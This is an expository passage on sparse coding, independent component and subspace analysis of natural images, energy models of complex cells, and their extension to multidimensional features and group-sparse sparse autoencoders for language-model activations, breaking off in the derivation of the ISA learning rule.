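# Subspace, topographic and complex-valued sparse coding of images, and group-sparse dictionaries for network activations

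## Linear image models, complex cells and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding describes an input, such as a small piece of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. In its ordinary form, each pattern has one weight, which measures how much of that pattern the input contains. Some image features need more than one number, so subspace, topographic and complex-valued sparse coding tie several weights together. Modellers of natural images developed these variants around and after 2000, with the complex cells of visual cortex in mind. These neurons respond to an edge of a given orientation largely regardless of its exact position. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found features in artificial neural networks that also need more than one number, and they proposed dictionaries whose basic unit is a group of directions.

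### An image patch as a weighted sum

A greyscale image patch is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A linear image model writes the grid as a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by a number:

I(x, y) = s₁A₁(x, y) + s₂A₂(x, y) + … + sₘAₘ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at pixel (x, y). The patterns Aᵢ, called basis functions, are the same for every patch and together make up the dictionary. The coefficients sᵢ change from patch to patch. Building an image by adding patterns in this way is called linear superposition.

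*Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009), a textbook on the statistical modelling of vision, gives a toy example in which every patch is three pixels wide and two high and contains only vertical lines. Three basis functions, one for each column, are enough to represent these patches. A patch whose left column has brightness 4 gets the coefficients (4, 0, 0), and a patch whose outer columns both have brightness 2 gets (2, 0, 2). Three coefficients can replace six pixel values because the dictionary fits the structure of the data. However, these basis functions cannot produce a patch with a single bright pixel. A dictionary that can rebuild any patch needs at least as many basis functions as pixels.

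If the dictionary has exactly as many basis functions as pixels, and no basis function is a weighted sum of the others, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, sᵢ = Σ Wᵢ(x, y) I(x, y). The grid of weights Wᵢ is a linear filter. If the basis functions also have unit length and are at right angles to one another, each filter is identical to its basis function.

### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

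Many dictionaries can reconstruct every patch, so a learning method needs another criterion for choosing one. Principal component analysis picks the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field showed that for patches of natural scenes these directions are patterns that spread over the whole patch, and that most of them don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell in the visual cortex. They explained that the method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while a line or an edge is a relation among many pixels.

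They tried a different criterion, on the conjecture that a few descriptors out of a large set suffice for any one natural image. Apart from a scaling constant, their cost for a patch is

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ sᵢAᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(sᵢ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparseness penalty, and λ sets its weight. Olshausen and Field used |s|, log(1 + s²) and −exp(−s²) for S, with similar results. Among sets of coefficients with the same sum of squares, all three penalties favour the set with the fewest non-zero members. During learning, an inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E for each patch. An outer loop then moves the basis functions a small step in the direction that lowers E on average over many patches. Olshausen and Field also kept rescaling the basis functions so that every coefficient had the same variance;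 otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty by making the basis functions larger and the coefficients smaller.

The method first recovered the known sparse parts of artificial test images. Olshausen and Field then trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, using about 400,000 image presentations. The great majority of the learned functions were small striped patches, each confined to one place, one orientation and one range of stripe widths. Simple cells, the best-understood neurons of primary visual cortex, also have these properties. The numerical match was only fair, since the learned functions had an average frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells. The algorithm used only the photographs and the two terms of the cost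 function, with no built-in information about edges or neurons.

Independent component analysis (ICA) arrives at much the same dictionaries from probability theory. It treats the coefficients as random variables and looks for the linear transform that makes them statistically independent, so that, as Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, put it in plain terms, knowing one coefficient of a patch gives as little information as possible about the others. Formally, the joint probability density is a product:

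p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p₁(s₁) p₂(s₂) … pₙ(sₙ)

Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. If two coefficients are independent, any function of one is uncorrelated with any function of the other, including their squares. Two uncorrelated coefficients can easily have correlated squares.

The link with sparse coding is the penalty. If −S(s) is read, up to constants, as the log probability of a coefficient, then summing penalties over coefficients corresponds to multiplying their probabilities, which is again the independence assumption. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) state in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* that the two methods are identical when the reconstruction error is zero and the dictionary has no more elements than the image has pixels.

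Most of this work starts with whitening, a linear transform that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with unit variance. For patches of 32 by 32 pixels, Hyvärinen and colleagues subtract the mean brightness, compute the principal components, keep the first 256 and divide each by its standard deviation. The whitened data has the same variance in every direction and stays white under any rotation, so whitening alone cannot find the independent components. ICA must then choose a rotation using information beyond correlations. Gaussian data contains no such information, because a whitened Gaussian distribution is the same under every rotation. ICA therefore requires coefficients with non-Gaussian distributions. Sparse coefficients meet this requirement because they are near zero most of the time and occasionally very large.

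### Simple cells, complex cells and the energy model

Hubel and Wiesel (1962) introduced the division of visual neurons into simple and complex cells in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field where light affects its firing. According to the criteria listed in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, a simple cell has distinct regions where light excites or inhibits it, it sums light over these regions roughly linearly, and its excitation and inhibition balance out under diffuse light. Cells that do not meet these criteria are complex cells, which are much less sensitive to the position of the stimulus.

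A linear filter is thus a reasonable first model of a simple cell. Its weights are usually given by a Gabor function, a sinusoidal wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope. The function's parameters include location, orientation, frequency and phase. The phase determines where the wave's stripes fall in the receptive field, for instance whether the centre lies on an excitatory stripe or on the border between two stripes. A filter can have a negative output but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so modellers represent each filter with two cells of opposite polarity, one for its positive outputs and one for its negative outputs.

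A linear filter cannot model a complex cell. Typical complex cells respond to a bar of the right orientation at the right location, and respond about as strongly when the bar changes from white on black to black on white. A linear filter behaves differently, as its response to a grating shows. A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, here around a mean of zero. Shifting it by half a cycle swaps light and dark, which multiplies the image by −1 and so changes the sign of the filter's output. If the filter gives the same output for every phase of the grating, that output must equal its own negative, so it must be zero.

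The standard way out is to combine two filters nonlinearly. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, used it to build a motion detector whose response does not flicker as a pattern drifts past, and the same construction, without the time dimension, is the energy model of the complex cell. It works as follows for a grating of contrast A, phase p and frequency ω. By the rule for the cosine of a difference,

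A cos(ωx − p) = (A cos p) cos(ωx) + (A sin p) sin(ωx)

Every phase of the grating is therefore a weighted sum of two fixed gratings a quarter of a cycle apart. Take two filters with these shapes, scaled so that each gives an output of 1 to its own grating at contrast 1. Over a whole number of cycles each gives 0 to the other's grating. Their outputs are then A cos p and A sin p. Both swing between A and −A as the phase changes, but the sum of their squares is A²(cos² p + sin² p) = A². For a grating with A = 10 the numbers are these:

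| Phase p | First filter, A cos p | Second filter, A sin p | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 45° | 7.1 | 7.1 | 100 | 14.1 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 180° | −10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

At a phase of 90°, the first filter's output is zero even though the grating is at full contrast, and at 180° its output is negative. We can't determine from either filter alone whether the grating is present. Together, their outputs give both the contrast, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the phase, which is the angle of the point (A cos p, A sin p).

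With Gabor functions instead of endless gratings, the cancellation is approximate, but Adelson and Bergen point out that it is close enough to keep the response to a drifting grating constant, as in many complex cells. Hyvärinen and colleagues caution that the energy model describes a complex cell's response and should not be read directly as a wiring diagram in which the cell adds up the squared outputs of simple cells.

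The last column of the table gives the sparseness penalty on the two coefficients when S(s) = |s|. Ordinary sparse coding penalises the same grating at the same contrast 41 per cent more at 45° than at 0°. Olshausen and Field wanted the penalty to be higher when two coefficients share activity equally than when one carries all of it. That is sensible when the coefficients represent two separate things, but here they represent one thing at different phases, and a grating at 45° is no more complicated than a grating at 0°. A larger dictionary partly reduces this problem. With a third basis function at 45°, the worst case between 0° and 45° is at 22.5°, where the penalty is about 8 per cent higher than at 0°. Adding more functions reduces the excess further, but spreads the single grating over many dictionary entries.

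The independence assumption fails on the same example. If all phases are equally common, the two outputs are uncorrelated. But both are zero when the patch contains no such grating, and at least one is large when it contains a strong one, so each output carries information about the other. Olshausen and colleagues cite an observation by Zetzsche and co-workers that pairs of Gabor filters a quarter-cycle apart behave this way on images. The joint distribution of the filters' outputs is sparse and circularly symmetric, with no preferred phase.

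Olshausen and Field ended their 1996 paper by naming complex responses as an open challenge and asking whether the statistical dependence that remains in natural images might account for them. A few years later, Hoyer and Hyvärinen responded by learning groups of basis functions, or feature subspaces, from images.

### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study artificial networks now apply sparse coding to activations instead of image patches. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one of its layers for one input position, such as one word in a text. The usual working assumption is that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This is the same linear superposition that the image models assume.

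In this field, superposition has a narrower sense: a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120° to each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, projecting the activations onto either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and ignoring negative values removes this error. When several features are present at once, the errors add up and ignoring negative values may not be enough, so the scheme depends on few features being active at a time. Olshausen and Field (1997) had met the same geometry in image modelling. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, they studied dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, where the basis functions necessarily overlap.

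A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from activations. For an activation vector **x** the basic version computes

fᵢ = max(0, **wᵢ** · **x** + cᵢ)

**x̂** = **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + fₘ**dₘ**

In the first line, each unit i takes a weighted sum of the activation, adds an offset cᵢ and sets any negative result to zero. In the second line, the reconstruction **x̂** is a constant vector **b** plus the units' output directions **dᵢ**, each multiplied by its unit's value fᵢ. Training minimises the squared error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² plus λ times the sum of the fᵢ. It holds the lengths of the output directions fixed for the same reason that Olshausen and Field rescaled their basis functions, and the objective is essentially the one they used in 1996. The main practical difference is that an SAE is faster, because it computes its coefficients in one pass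 through the first line, while the image model searches for the best coefficients for every patch.

Each SAE unit has one output direction and one nonnegative activation. The grating's two coefficients, which can be positive or negative, would therefore need four units, much as one filter needed two cells. The penalty is a sum of separate terms for each unit, as it was for the coefficients of an image patch, so it doesn't group related units. An SAE therefore makes the same assumption that a feature is a single direction, but researchers have since found features in activations that form rings and curves.

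## What makes a feature irreducibly multidimensional

We can always write a two-dimensional feature as a sum of two one-dimensional ones, because any point in a plane has two coordinates. The grating in the energy model has the coefficients A cos p and A sin p, and an ordinary dictionary could list its two directions as separate entries. To call the grating a single feature, we need a reason to group the two coefficients. Signal-processing researchers gave one around 2000: no linear change of coordinates makes the coefficients independent. In 2024, language-model researchers added a second condition and changed some details of the first, so the two definitions disagree on several simple cases.

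### Independent groups of coefficients

In ordinary ICA, the data determine only the line on which a basis function lies, not its length, because doubling the basis function and halving its coefficient gives the same image. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, therefore restated ICA as a decomposition into one-dimensional subspaces, showed that this decomposition is unique, and then allowed the subspaces to have more dimensions.

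This leaves open how large each subspace should be. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, settled the question with a definition of irreducibility. Let **X** be a random vector, such as the list of all coefficients of a patch. A vector **Y** is an independent component of **X** if some invertible linear map turns **X** into a pair (**Y**, **Z**) whose two parts are statistically independent. **X** is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension than itself. The task is then to find an invertible matrix W such that

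W**X** = (**S**₁, **S**₂, …, **S**ₖ)

where the groups **S**ᵢ are independent of one another and each group is irreducible. Without the last condition, a single group containing everything would be a valid answer.

Theis showed that if **X** has a finite covariance and no Gaussian independent component, this decomposition exists and is unique up to reordering groups of equal dimension and applying an invertible linear map inside a group. The data therefore determine the number of groups and their dimensions, but not the axes inside a group. For the grating, the data determine the plane, but gratings at phases of 30° and 120° span it just as well as gratings at 0° and 90°.

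Gaussian components need separate treatment because ICA cannot determine a rotation for them. A more general theorem in the same paper puts them all into one block. The axes within that block remain undetermined, but the rest of the decomposition is still unique. Gutch and Theis stated the uniqueness result in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility* (2007) and gave an algorithm based on the proof in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012).

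Theis also ran ordinary ICA on data that violate its assumptions, a linear mixture of an irreducible two-dimensional component and a one-dimensional component. In 100 runs, none of three standard algorithms (FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax) recovered the original mixing matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax still found the correct subspaces. They separated the two-dimensional component from the one-dimensional one, but also split the two-dimensional component along some pair of axes.

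Uniqueness holds for exact distributions, but a finite sample always contains small accidental dependencies. A strict test would find that every group depends slightly on every other and return one group of full dimension. Theis's algorithm therefore treats dependencies below a threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.1, it recovered every block size in 100 artificial 40-by-40 matrices, which were built from ten hidden blocks of sizes 1 to 6, then mixed and corrupted with noise. The threshold is not easy to choose in general.

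### Why no linear map separates a pair of image filters

The case for irreducible features in images rests on the joint distribution of two filters a quarter-cycle apart. Zetzsche, Krieger and Wegmann (1999), in *The Atoms of Vision*, argued that natural images have a radially separable probability density. Such a density is a function of the pair's amplitude r multiplied by a function of its phase θ. If all phases are equally likely, the function of θ is constant and the contours of equal probability are circles. The distribution is also sparse, with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Zetzsche and colleagues concluded that amplitude and phase are a more efficient code than the two filter outputs, and reported that people's ability to tell Gabor patches apart fits a polar code.

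To show that the pair is irreducible, suppose that some linear map makes the two coordinates independent, and rescale the new coordinates to unit variance. Independent coordinates are uncorrelated, so the new pair is white. The original pair is also white, up to a common scale, because its distribution is circular. A linear map from white data to white data can only be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Neither changes a circular distribution, so the original coordinates must already have been independent.

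A circular distribution with independent coordinates must be Gaussian. Let u = s₁² and v = s₂². Because the distribution is circular, the logarithm of its density is a function F(u + v). Because the coordinates are independent, it is also a sum G(u) + H(v). Raising v from zero to any given value therefore changes F by the same amount for every u. If the density is smooth, F must then be a straight line, F = C − k(u + v), so the density is proportional to exp(−k(s₁² + s₂²)), which is a Gaussian. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, credit Nash and Klamkin with the general version for elliptical distributions in any number of dimensions.

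The filter outputs have heavy tails, so they are not Gaussian. Their coordinates are therefore dependent, and no linear map can make them independent. ICA does no better than whitening here, because rotating the whitened pair does not change how dependent its coordinates are.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether the distribution is circular. Lyu and Simoncelli found that elliptical densities describe the responses of neighbouring filters better than linear mixtures of independent sources do. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues, 2014) reports that, over a whole image, the responses of two orthogonal oriented filters are roughly circular and heavy-tailed. Within small neighbourhoods, though, the responses often lie close to a line, and the direction of the line changes from place to place. This local structure mostly disappears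 when noise with the same frequency spectrum replaces the photograph. The circular distribution over the whole image is therefore an average of many tilted ellipses. The pair is still irreducible, because the definition concerns the distribution over all inputs, but a circular distribution doesn't prove that the pair is a single feature with a phase.

Irreducibility alone doesn't determine which coefficients to group. If every coefficient in a patch depends on the patch's overall contrast, then strictly speaking the whole patch is one irreducible vector. Practical models need a weaker standard, in which dependence is strong within groups and weak between them.

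The result also applies only to linear maps. In a circular distribution, amplitude and phase are independent, so changing to polar coordinates separates the pair. Lyu and Simoncelli use a different nonlinear map, which keeps the direction of each whitened vector and adjusts its length to make the distribution Gaussian. For data that are exactly elliptical, this removes all dependence between the coordinates. On photographs, it removed much more dependence than ICA did.

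### Energy correlation

The simplest sign of this dependence is a correlation between squares. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, call it a correlation of energies, where the energy of a coefficient is its square. They give a simple model that produces it:

s₁ = σz₁,  s₂ = σz₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are independent, with mean zero and unit variance, and σ is a random scale that both coefficients share. The coefficients are uncorrelated because z₁ and z₂ have independent signs. Their energies are correlated, because a large σ makes both coefficients likely to be large:

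cov(s₁², s₂²) = E[σ⁴] − (E[σ²])² = var(σ²)

For example, let z₁ and z₂ be standard Gaussian, and let σ² be 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. The mean of σ² is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so each coefficient has unit variance. The mean of σ⁴ is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the covariance of the energies is 10 − 1 = 9. The fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3, so each energy has variance 3 × 10 − 1 = 29. The correlation between the energies is therefore 9/29, or about 0.31, while the correlation between the coefficients is 0.

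The dependence between s₁ and s₂ is strong, even though their energy correlation is only 0.31. The probability that s₂ is non-zero rises from one tenth to 1 once we know that s₁ is non-zero. The correlation can't be much higher in this model, because z₁ and z₂ add independent variation to the energies. If var(σ²) is V and the coefficients have unit variance, the energy correlation is V/(3V + 2), which is always below one third.

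The example also shows why a linear map doesn't make the coefficients independent. Both coefficients are zero on 90 per cent of inputs. If they were independent, they would both be zero on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. Any other pair of linear coordinates for the plane has the same problem, since both coordinates are zero on exactly the same inputs as s₁ and s₂.

For circular distributions, energy correlation and heavy tails are two measures of the same thing. The usual measure of heavy tails is the excess kurtosis, E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])², which is zero for a Gaussian. In any circular pair, the covariance of the energies is one third of the excess kurtosis. In the example, the excess kurtosis is 27 and the covariance is 9.

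A ring of fixed radius is also circular, but its tails are lighter than a Gaussian's. Since s₁² + s₂² is constant on the ring, one energy falls by exactly as much as the other rises, and the energy correlation is −1. If the ring feature is present on only a tenth of inputs and both coefficients are zero otherwise, the energy correlation over all inputs becomes 0.29, almost the same as for the Gaussian pair. When features are rare, energy correlation mainly measures whether two coefficients are active on the same inputs and gives little information about the shape they form when active.

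### Separable features and mixtures

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a vector of d numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset. For instance, a function that maps number words to their values is a one-dimensional feature that is active on number words. The probabilities in the paper's definition are taken over active inputs only.

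To test whether a feature **f** is reducible, they rotate and shift its coordinates and split the result into two shorter vectors, **a** and **b**. The feature is reducible if at least one rotation and shift satisfies either of these conditions:

1. The feature is separable: p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**) p(**b**).
2. The feature is a mixture: p(**a**, **b**) = w q(**a**) δ(**b**) + (1 − w) r(**a**, **b**), with w between 0 and 1 and no overlap between the two parts.

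δ(**b**) means that all the probability lies at **b** = 0, so in a two-dimensional mixture, a share w of the active inputs falls on a straight line. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of place names as a possible separable feature, and the breed of a dog as a possible mixture. Latitude and longitude often occur together, but they don't need to be one feature if one gives no information about the other. Dog breeds share a topic, but each breed can have its own direction.

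In the shared-variance example, the pair of coefficients is irreducible over all inputs, in the sense of multidimensional ICA. It is separable when only active inputs are considered, because on the tenth of inputs where σ² = 10 the coefficients are two independent Gaussians. If σ takes many values while the feature is active, as the contrast of a grating does, the active pair is circular and non-Gaussian, so it is irreducible under both definitions.

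Real distributions rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between **a** and **b** over all rotations:

S(**f**) = min I(**a**; **b**)

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. A low index therefore means that the feature is nearly separable. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fit into a narrow band around a line (or, in higher dimensions, a hyperplane):

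M_ε(**f**) = max P( |**v** · **f** + c| < ε √E[(**v** · **f** + c)²] )

The mixture index is a maximum over all directions **v** and offsets c, and a high value means the feature resembles a mixture. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Engels and colleagues estimate both indices for two-dimensional point clouds. For separability, they try 1,000 rotation angles, bin the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle and compute the mutual information from the counts. For the mixture index, they replace the band's sharp edge with a smooth one that they gradually sharpen, and they adjust the band by gradient descent for 10,000 steps.

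The paper sets no fixed cut-off for the share of points in the band that makes a feature a mixture. In tests on artificial features, Engels and colleagues judged those with 64 and 26 per cent of their points in the band to be likely mixtures, and one with 18 per cent to be an unlikely one. With ε = 0.1, a perfectly even ring would score about 22 per cent, because a band just inside its edge follows the curve for some distance. A Gaussian cloud would score only 8 per cent. The ring therefore looks more like a mixture than the Gaussian does, although the ring is irreducible and the Gaussian is not. Only the separability index ranks them correctly, since it is zero for the Gaussian and high for the ring.

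Both indices describe the distribution of activations, which Engels and colleagues list as a limitation. A network's activations could form a perfect ring while its later layers use only one of the two coordinates. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on interventions, in which a subspace represents a quantity if replacing its content with that from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer, and is reducible if it splits into smaller subspaces whose effects can be computed separately. They did not adopt this definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, so it can't guide a search for unknown features.

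### Where the definitions agree and disagree

The table applies both definitions to six kinds of coefficient pair.

| Pair of coefficients | Multidimensional ICA | Engels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Circular and heavy-tailed when active | Irreducible | Irreducible |
| Independent when active, always active together, often both zero | Irreducible | Reducible (separable) |
| Never active together | Irreducible | Reducible (mixture) |
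| Independent and non-Gaussian, always active, on directions that are not perpendicular | Reducible | Irreducible |
| On a ring or another curve without straight stretches | Irreducible | Irreducible |
| Correlated Gaussian | Reducible | Reducible (separable) |

Two features that never occur together are dependent. If their strengths vary, their joint values form an L along two axes. Independent coordinates would have to fill a rectangle, and no linear map turns an L into a rectangle, so the pair is irreducible in the sense of multidimensional ICA. The pair is also a clear mixture, because one coefficient is zero whenever the other is active. The mixture condition is more useful for a sparse dictionary, because one entry per feature already represents the pair with a single active coefficient at a time, and grouping the entries would not reduce the number of active coefficients.

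This dependence again looks stronger or weaker depending on which inputs we count. If each feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs, the two would occur together by chance on only 1 input in 10,000. Over all inputs, the presence of one feature carries about 0.00015 bits of information about the presence of the other, which would be hard to detect in a finite sample. Among inputs that contain one of the two, it carries one bit.

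The fourth row of the table reflects the kind of map that each definition allows. If two independent, non-Gaussian features have directions 60° apart, an invertible linear map can widen the angle to 90° and recover them. Engels and colleagues' definition permits only rotations and shifts, which preserve the angle, and no rotation makes the coordinates independent. Taken literally, the definition therefore classifies two ordinary features as one irreducible feature. This can happen in networks because superposition gives features overlapping directions, although a small overlap would leave the separability index close to zero. Whitening the plane before the test would remove the problem.

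A single number, the angle, is enough to describe a point on a ring, but both definitions count linear coordinates, so a ring is two-dimensional. So is an open curve such as the points (t, t²). Engels and colleagues still regard such features as linear in one sense, because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Even the slightest bend in a line adds a second dimension in principle, but the grid used to estimate mutual information is too coarse to detect very shallow arcs. Its cells are 0.15 wide, on a scale where the root-mean-square distance of the points from their mean is about 1.4. An arc that fits into one row of cells has an estimated separability index of zero.

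A correlated Gaussian pair is reducible under both definitions, because rotating it to its principal axes makes the coordinates independent. For two coefficients with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, these axes are the normalized sum and difference, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. But this split doesn't identify two underlying features, because a whitened Gaussian has no preferred axes.

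## Independent subspace analysis

Cardoso's multidimensional ICA divides the coefficients into independent groups but does not specify the distribution within each group. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) specified this distribution using an idea from Teuvo Kohonen, who measured the strength of a feature by the length of the input's projection onto a small subspace. Their model, independent subspace analysis (ISA), learned groups of filters from photographs that responded much like complex cells. Theis later used the same name for the general problem, in which a group can have any distribution.

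### Kohonen's feature subspaces

Kohonen replaced the single template of a linear filter with a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors. If the basis vectors show a shape at several positions, the subspace contains the shape at each of them. It often contains a fair approximation at positions in between, because the average of two neighbouring templates resembles a template halfway between them.

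To see how well an input **z** matches a subspace, take basis vectors **b**₁, …, **b**ₘ of unit length and at right angles to one another, and project **z** onto the subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖**z** − projection‖² = ‖**z**‖² − [(**b**₁ · **z**)² + … + (**b**ₘ · **z**)²]

Among inputs of equal length, the one closest to the subspace therefore has the largest sum of squares. The energy model uses the same sum, but with two filters instead of m.

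Kohonen (1996), in *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*, described a network that learns such subspaces. Its units form a grid, and each unit has its own subspace. The training data come in episodes, which are short runs of inputs that belong together, such as one pattern at several positions. Nong, in *A principal components analysis self-organizing neural network model and computational experiment*, lists the steps for each episode:

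1. Every unit projects all inputs of the episode onto its subspace, and the unit with the largest total squared projection wins the whole episode.
2. The algorithm rotates the winner's basis vectors towards the inputs. It does the same for the winner's neighbours on the grid, with smaller steps for more distant units.
3. It restores the basis vectors to unit length and right angles.

Since one unit has to represent the whole episode, its subspace comes to include all versions of the pattern. The invariance therefore depends on how the experimenter puts the episodes together. Kohonen obtained translation-invariant filters from displaced or moving patterns, and different filters when he rotated or zoomed the pictures during training. In *Self-Organized Formation of Various Invariant-Feature Filters in the Adaptive-Subspace SOM*, he writes that if the data contain several kinds of transformation,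 different units become tuned to different kinds.

### The likelihood

ISA keeps the linear image model, in which a patch is a sum of many features at once. After whitening, the patch is a vector **z**, and each coefficient is the output of one filter, sᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **z**. Hyvärinen and Hoyer divide the coefficients into groups of equal size. If S(k) is the set of coefficients in group k, the norm of the group is

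eₖ = √( Σ sᵢ² ), summed over i in S(k)

They interpret the coefficients as the outputs of simple cells and the norm as the response of a complex cell.

The model makes two assumptions about the coefficients. The groups are independent of one another, as in Cardoso's model, and the density inside a group depends only on the norm. A density of this kind is spherically symmetric, which means that rotating the coefficients within the group doesn't change it. In two dimensions it is the circular distribution that Zetzsche and colleagues described for filters a quarter-cycle apart. For T patches, the log-likelihood of the filters is

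log L = Σₜ Σₖ log p(eₖ²) + T log |det W|

The first term sums the log density of each group's coefficients over all groups and patches, with the density p written as a function of the squared norm. In the second term, W is the matrix whose rows are the filters, and its determinant measures how much the filters stretch volumes. If the filters are orthonormal, as they can be on whitened data, the determinant is 1 or −1 and the second term is zero. With one coefficient per group, the model reduces to ordinary ICA with symmetric distributions.

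The density still needs a specific form. Hyvärinen and Hoyer used

log p(eₖ²) = −αeₖ + β

where α sets the scale and β makes the total probability equal to 1. For coefficients with unit variance, α is √(m + 1), where m is the group size. With this choice, the log-likelihood is a constant minus α times the sum of all group norms over all patches. The best filters are therefore those with the smallest total group norm, whatever the value of α.

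This density also fits the shared-variance model of the previous section. Multiplying independent Gaussian variables by the same random scale σₖ produces a spherically symmetric group. Each group in ISA has its own σₖ, unlike in a model where one scale represents the contrast of the whole patch. For a group of two with Hyvärinen and Hoyer's density, the coefficients are uncorrelated, but their energies have a correlation of 1/6.

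### Penalising the norm of a group

As in ordinary sparse coding, the negative log-likelihood acts as a penalty, but it sums group norms instead of absolute values. To compare the two penalties, take a group of two coefficients, (cos t, sin t), which form a vector of length 1 at angle t.

| Angle t | Sum of absolute values | Group norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° | 1.31 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1 |
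| Average over all angles | 1.27 | 1 |

The group norm therefore removes the extra penalty that ordinary sparse coding puts on some phases of a grating. The difference grows with group size. For a unit vector in four dimensions, the sum of absolute values ranges from 1 to 2 and averages 1.70, while the group norm is still 1.

The square root in the norm is essential. If the penalty were the sum of squares without a root, each group would have a Gaussian density. The total over all groups would equal the squared length of the whitened patch, which is the same for every set of orthonormal filters, so the penalty could not favor one set over another. With the square root, the penalty depends on how the energy is spread over groups. A total energy of 100 gives a penalty of 10 if it all falls in one group, and 20 if it is spread evenly over four groups, each with a norm of 5. How the energy is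 spread inside a group does not affect the penalty. The penalty therefore favors few active groups but does not favor zeros inside an active group, a property called group sparsity or block sparsity.

Group sparsity also determines which filters are grouped together. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this with the central limit theorem. The sum of the energies of independent coefficients is closer to Gaussian, and so less sparse, than the individual energies. If the coefficients are strong at the same time, the sum stays sparse.

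Suppose that four coefficients a, b, c and d are each zero on 90 per cent of patches and Gaussian with variance 10 on the rest. The coefficients a and b are always active together, as are c and d, but the two pairs are independent of each other. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, their norms add up to 0.79 on average. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, the sum rises to 0.99, because each group is active on 19 per cent of patches instead of 10. The sum of the four absolute values averages 1.01 in both cases, so a coordinate penalty is the same for both groupings.

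The basis inside a group is arbitrary, as in Theis's uniqueness result, because rotating the group's filters among themselves changes neither the norms nor the likelihood. A picture of a learned group's filters therefore shows one of infinitely many possible bases, and a second training run can return the same subspace with different filters. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrated this with random weighted sums of the four filters in one learned group, which all looked like versions of the same feature.

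### How sparse the norms are

Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, a short companion paper, describe a sparse group as one whose norm is "most of the time very near to zero". This is misleading for the density they used. The density of the coefficients is highest at the origin, but in four dimensions there is very little volume near the origin. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows with r³, so the norm has a density proportional to

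r³ exp(−√5 r)

This density is zero at r = 0 and peaks at r = 3/√5, or about 1.34. The table compares it with the norm of four independent Gaussian coefficients, also with unit variance.

| Norm of a group of four | ISA density | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Mean | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Share of patches with norm below 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
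| Share of patches with norm above 4 | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Here "sparse" means that a group's norm varies more than it would under a Gaussian, with more very small and very large values. A group can be sparse in this sense without being inactive on most patches, whereas in the example with a, b, c and d, each correctly chosen group has a norm of exactly zero on 90 per cent of patches. Hyvärinen and Hoyer justified a sparse density by noting that image data projected onto practically any subspace has heavier tails than a Gaussian. They did not fit the exact shape of the density to the data.

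### The learning rule

ISA learns by gradient ascent on the likelihood. For filter **w**ᵢ in group k, each patch contributes a change

Δ**w**ᵢ ∝ **z** × sᵢ × g(eₖ²),  with g(u) = −α / (2√u)

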